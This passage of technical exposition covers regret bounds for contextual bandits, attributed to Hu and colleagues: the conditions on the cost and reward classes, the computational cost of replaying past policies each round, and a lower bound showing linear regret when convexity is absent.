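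The bound does not contain the eluder dimension, but it has other conditions. In the example with 1,000 actions, the reward term still contains √1,000, now because of the number of actions. An extension to infinitely many actions needs a further condition on the reward class. Contexts must come independently from a fixed distribution. The class of cost functions must contain every average of its members and still have a small covering, and Hu and colleagues prove that this keeps its eluder dimension small. In their comparison with the earlier bound, the improvement is only logarithmic for costs but polynomial for rewards.

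The computation per round also grows, because the learner has to replay all its earlier policies on each new patient's data to find how often it would have chosen each action. Round t therefore involves t optimisation problems, for a total of about 50 million over 10,000 rounds.

If the cost class does not contain all averages of its members, the learner can add them, but this may make the class much larger. Hu and colleagues show that without convexity or some other structure, regret can grow linearly even when the class has a small covering and the regression fits all past data perfectly.
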